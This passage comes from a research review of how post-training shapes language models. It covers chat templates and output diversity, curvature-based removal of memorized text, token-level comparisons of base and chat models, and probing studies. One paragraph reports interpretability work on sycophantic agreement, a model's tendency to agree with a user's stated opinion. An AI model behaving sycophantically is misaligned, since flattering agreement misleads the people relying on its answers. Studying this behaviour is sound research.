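In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and compared it with its base version. On IFEval, which tests conventional instructions, the fine-tuned model scored 31 per cent with the template and 16 per cent without it, while the base model scored 18 per cent. On the math problems in GSM8K, the fine-tuned model scored 39 per cent with the template and 24 per cent without it, while the base model scored 26 per cent. A reward model also rated the answers written with the template higher. Leaving out the template thus seems to remove some of the effects of the assistant's training, including some the user may want.

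Some of the extra variety may come from the mismatch between training and prompting rather than from the missing template itself. Yun and colleagues removed the mismatch by training another copy on plain instructions and prompting it the same way. Its diversity was only slightly higher than the template model's on two of the three story tests (0.40 compared with 0.36, and 0.39 compared with 0.38), but much higher on the third. It followed instructions as well as the template model did, which suggests that fine-tuning can sometimes preserve variety without making the model less useful.

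They also kept the template and asked a small Llama model to be creative. The table shows some of the results. The story rows give embedding distances, and the other rows give the entropy of the topics or titles in the answers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Template | Template and request for creativity | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
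| Short everyday stories | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| News topics | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Travel recommendations | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Book recommendations | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The request barely affected the stories but raised the diversity of travel recommendations above the level without a template. It made book recommendations much less diverse, perhaps because the model kept recommending the same few "creative" books. That would fit the explanation behind Verbalized Sampling that a new request can replace one default with another. The entropy figures need some caution because many exceed 1, the maximum the published formula allows.

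The chat template may also affect how well a model uses information in the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuned models became worse at extracting information from a user's text when the prompt used the template. An earlier version (2024) reports that few examples in three common instruction datasets depend on such information, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text too little weight. Adding an indicator to the examples that did depend on the user's text improved later performance. Most of these tests involve finding an answer in a passage, so they don't show whether the template also makes a memorized answer harder to override.

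### Whether prompting can undo a loss from training

The success of Verbalized Sampling seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 checkpoints, which concludes that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning when the model is used rather than trained. They base this conclusion mainly on a test of the Think models. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer, so that the model went straight to its final response. If reasoning at length had caused the uniform answers, diversity should have recovered.

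Switching the Think model to direct answers mostly did not restore its diversity at any stage of post-training. The exceptions were small, with embedding distance rising by 0.046 on story prompts and 0.025 on IFEval, roughly a seventh of what the model had lost on each. Accuracy changed much more, falling by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The test supports the advice Karouzos and colleagues give practitioners, that this switch won't restore diversity.

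It does not support the same conclusion about every prompt, because the request stayed the same. Olmo 3 was still asked for one answer at a time rather than a distribution of answers, and Zhang and colleagues also found severe collapse with requests for a single answer.

Whether the two studies conflict depends on what "addressed" means. The Tulu 3 result contradicts the claim that no prompt can recover a substantial part of the lost diversity, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that prompting can't undo the whole loss, since Tulu 3 remained well below its base model. Yun and colleagues similarly overstate their result in concluding that surface-level prompting can't easily overcome the template's constraints. They tested one request for creativity on one small model, and Verbalized Sampling also changes only the wording of the prompt.

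All of these results are compatible with the claim that collapse lies in the weights. A model's weights determine its answers to every prompt, so training can make the answers to one request nearly uniform while another request still gets varied answers. The results are also compatible with lower steerability, because in Verbalized Sampling the user states what she wants, whereas in Spectrum Suite the model has to infer it from examples.

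Differences between the models, such as size, could still matter. Tulu 3 had 70 billion parameters and Olmo 3 had 7 billion, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more. Running Verbalized Sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, with the same tasks and diversity measure, would show whether the original conclusion holds for that family.

### A direct comparison of both kinds of default

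None of these experiments compares memorized continuations with trained habits under the same conditions. Goyal and colleagues followed memorized proverbs through fine-tuning but included no trained habit. Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the responses were at every stage of post-training but did not test instructions that opposed the usual answer. A direct comparison would need to test both kinds of response in one model, with the same instructions and measurements at every checkpoint.

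The defaults being compared would have to be similar in form. Replacing one word in a proverb is much easier than avoiding lists throughout a long answer, so a difference between those tasks would be weak evidence about the effect of origin. A fairer pair would be the last word of a proverb and the model's most common one-word answer to a request such as "Name a tree". In both cases, the prompt could tell the model not to use that particular word. Naming the word might make it more likely, but this would apply to both defaults.

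The two responses would also have to be equally strong before the instruction. Suppose the finished model prefers "fonder" to its most likely alternative by 9:1. The researchers would pair it with a favourite word that also leads by 9:1, then measure both odds again with the instruction. If both fell to 1:2, the instruction would have worked equally well. If the proverb fell to 1:2 and the favourite word only to 4:1, the trained habit would be harder to override. They would need many pairs, since any single proverb or word might be unusual.

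This matching has to use the finished model, because a base model may hardly show a trained habit. The researchers could then run the same tests on the checkpoints after SFT and DPO, on the base model and, if possible, on a version from before midtraining. They would give all of these the same plain-text prompt with a few examples. They would also test later checkpoints with the chat template, to separate the template's effect from that of the weights.

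The results could distinguish two ways preference training might strengthen a default. If training has only sharpened the base model's preferences, the instruction should shift the log-odds more after training than before. If the reward favours the default regardless of the instruction, the shift should stay the same, but the default would start with higher log-odds. The same comparison could include a reason for the instruction, examples of other people following it, or a request for several answers with probabilities.

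Sorting existing defaults by origin would be imperfect, since a favourite word may also have been common in pretraining text. Researchers could avoid this problem by creating the defaults themselves. They would teach each of several copies of one base model some invented sayings through continued pretraining and some invented preferences through preference optimization, until both were equally strong. Swapping which items each method teaches in different copies would ensure that a difference came from the training method and not from the words. Zhao and colleagues have already used SFT to plant a habit of mentioning goblins, so part of this procedure exists.

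## Evidence from weights and token probabilities

Prompting shows how a model responds to a request, but not which parts of the model produce the response. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can search for those parts and compare token probabilities before and after post-training. They have mostly used the search to study memorized text and the comparison to study the effects of post-training.

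### The search for recited text

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the weights involved in recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They found 442 paragraphs that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens when given the first 50. For these and other paragraphs, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how much a small change to each weight would alter the model's predictions. The memorized paragraphs had relatively larger gradients in the lower layers, which process the text first. One attention head (a component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones) in one of the lowest layers stood out, and it gave most of its attention to rare words.

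Stoehr and colleagues tested whether these weights mattered by retraining only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients. This erased the memorized paragraphs at least as well as retraining every weight, while retraining a random 0.1 per cent worked less well. Teaching the model a specific alternative to a paragraph was harder than making it forget the original.

Recitation also depended on particular cues. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token cut the matching text by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the recited part. On average, however, such replacements disrupted memorized continuations less than others.

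*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) examined idioms such as "play it by ear", which are much shorter than these paragraphs. Stoehr and colleagues cite it as further evidence that memorized words first become likely in the lower layers.

### Removing memorized text by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorized text without first listing what to remove. Their method uses curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Earlier work had found that curvature is high for individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can ruin exact recall.

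Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when one averages curvature over many texts, because directions in the weights that serve only a few passages then look flatter than those that serve most texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and zero for 9,999 other texts averages 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 10,000 averages 1.

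Researchers estimated the average loss curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text, using an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC combines statistics on the signals entering the matrix and the gradients at its output. The researchers used these statistics to split each matrix into components ranked by curvature. In one late layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to ordinary text.

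They then edited layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers. In two matrices of each layer, they kept the highest-ranked components that together accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. Before the edit, the model exactly reproduced 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized passages from its pretraining data. Afterwards, it reproduced 3.4 per cent. For famous historical quotations, the share whose last eight tokens the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. After a rival method trained on examples of memorized text was applied, the model still reproduced 60 per cent of the quotations.

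The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering from a supplied passage | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts without a passage | 74–86 |
| Math | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

In one math problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized such sums or used specialized components to calculate them.

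The edited model recited much less but could still use a supplied passage, and a model needs that combination to overcome a memorized answer. But Merullo and colleagues did not test the edited model on conflicts such as those in Memo Trap, so it is unknown whether it would write "heavy" when told to.

The most familiar text may also be the hardest to remove this way. The edit barely changed recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but recall of company chief executives fell by 78 per cent. A proverb that appears in many contexts might likewise survive. The average result for historical quotations could hide a similar difference between familiar and less familiar ones.

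Curvature may not be essential to the method either. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which ranks components by how much they contribute to the weight matrix and needs no text. In the 7B model it reduced recitation about as much as curvature did, to 3.0 per cent for the pretraining passages and 17.5 per cent for the quotations. Curvature worked better on quotations in a smaller model. Both edits made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and Merullo and colleagues warn that the memories may return with further training.

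They also edited late layers, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found the clearest signs of memorization in early ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models and the kinds of measurement differed. Stoehr and colleagues report that even in the model they studied, swapping internal values instead of calculating gradients pointed to different components.

### Which tokens change after post-training

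Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants built from them. The assistant answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same question and partial answer, then checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

Across 1,000 questions, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the chat version's token first in 77.7 per cent of cases and second or third in another 14.5 per cent. The remaining 7.8 per cent counted as shifted. Many of these were style or safety words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, both versions ranked "Chihuahua" first. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that most of its knowledge comes from pretraining.

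Counting shifted tokens can make a trained habit look smaller than it is. Lin and colleagues note that "Here" and "1" often introduce a list. Once an answer begins this way, a base model will tend to continue the list, so the later items will mostly count as unshifted. A page of bullet points can therefore count as only one or two shifted tokens. This probably helps explain why the two models' predictions became more alike as the answer went on.

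Ranks also don't show sharpening. In the earlier example of three equally good jokes, the favourite became more probable but was already ranked first, so this method would record no shift.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers appears to change even fewer tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared whole probability distributions instead of ranks. The team's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no token in common. The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on math, and at more than 98 per cent for another trained under tighter limits. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which reused Lin and colleagues' ranking method, also found fewer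 shifted tokens after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

The Qwen team then tested whether the changed tokens affected accuracy. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers raised accuracy towards that of the trained model. Inserting a similar share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers removed the gain. A few early choices can determine how a whole solution proceeds, much as "Here" can determine a layout.

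### How many continuations remain plausible

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured sharpening with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. They averaged the entropy of the model's choices over the length of the answer and took the exponential. A fair six-sided die has a branching factor of 6. If each of the three jokes were a single token, sharpening would lower the branching factor from 2.8 to 1.9, though the favourite stayed the same.

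Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt, excluding the least likely tokens at each step. The branching factor of Llama base models was usually two to five times that of the corresponding assistants. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where it could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the assistant. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent, but in the 13B version DPO had the larger effect (26 per cent, compared with 15). Both stages also reduced sampled diversity in the Olmo 3 tests.

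To test whether the base model had already learned predictable continuations, Yang and colleagues had an assistant model supply some of the words in its answers. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer, but whenever its top choice had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these interventions came near the beginning of the answer. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that post-training steers a model towards predictable continuations it had already learned.

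The experiment shows that an assistant's words can have this effect without any change to the base model's weights, but not that the words have to come from an assistant. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, and a confident opening by a human writer might have narrowed the answer just as much. The branching factor also tends to fall as any answer gets longer. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones, the branching factor rose sharply and then declined again, in both base models and assistants.

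Instructions can also raise the branching factor, as sometimes happened when more words were added to the list of prohibited words in one task. The longer list may have lowered the probability of the model's usual continuation, but the increase does not show that the model avoided the prohibited words. When the branching factor is low, it also does not show whether the remaining likely answer was the base model's most likely answer or a new one.

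### Comparing the internals of base models and assistants

Token probabilities can't show whether post-training built a new mechanism or strengthened an old one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined this question for the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. It identified the attention heads with the largest effects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated the analysis on the base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads and nine of the ten most important late heads were the same in both models. Post-training strengthened the components that carry the user's opinion but hardly changed those that retrieve the answer.

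This looks like sharpening inside the network, with post-training amplifying a mechanism the base model already had. However, the result covers only one behaviour in one model, and the two versions received differently formatted prompts because the base model has no chat template. A habit that the base model almost never shows, such as answering "serendipity", might have a different basis.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) looks for patterns of internal activity specific to a fine-tuned model. It found relevant patterns in all ten of its test models, each deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, and confirmed them by strengthening them and observing the effect. Ordinary post-training changes many behaviours at once, which makes any single habit harder to isolate.

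A model can also hold information that it does not use in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the models' internal values. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. On statements containing negations, probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every base model, but several of those models answered poorly until post-training corrected them.

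Laubrock used model stitching, which combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, to trace the change in the authorship judgments. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change arose during SFT and came from weights in the early layers. He also copied internal values from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onward, the change carried over when he copied the values at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the start of the answer. Copying the values for the text itself did not carry the change over. He concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turned information into an answer.

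These were judgments, not prepotent responses, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Still, the result suggests a possible explanation for some errors on altered puzzles. A model might represent that a boat is drifting and still give the answer for a boat under power. Probing models while they solve such puzzles would test this.

### Different methods, different questions

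The studies of recitation and trained habits measured different things, which may explain why recitation seems to depend on narrow, specialized components while trained habits seem to reuse general ones. Merullo and colleagues removed components from one model and observed what it could no longer do, whereas Lin and colleagues compared the outputs of two complete models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats finding what differs between two models as a separate task from finding where in a model a particular piece of information or behaviour has the most influence.

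Yang and colleagues connected the two lines of research in one check, which tested whether prompts had lower branching factors when they were estimated to be more similar to training data. The relationship was positive for some models, negative for others and often weak. The check did not test whether the models had memorized the answers.

Research on training updates also suggests that low curvature is not unique to memorized text. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers tends to avoid high-curvature weights, while SFT targets them. It identified those weights indirectly because calculating their curvature would have taken too much computation. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT does. *CurvDelta* (2026) confined fine-tuning to low-curvature directions, estimated with K-FAC, and models still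 learned math and programming. A trained habit could therefore lie in the same kind of direction as memorized text.

A response's place in the curvature ranking may depend more on how widely the model uses it than on which training stage taught it. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with Merullo and colleagues' experiment, in which common facts survived the edit. A habit of writing lists affects answers on thousands of subjects, so the weight components behind it might have high average curvature and survive too. A favourite answer to one unusual request might disappear along with the memorized passages.

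OLMo-2 7B would be a good model for testing this, because Merullo and colleagues have already edited it and Yang and colleagues have measured its branching factor at successive training stages. Researchers could remove the low-curvature components from the finished assistant and count how often it completes proverbs and writes lists when told not to. They would need to estimate curvature from conversations as well as web text. Components that produce lists may matter little for most web pages but a lot for chatbot answers, so their curvature ranking could depend on the text used.
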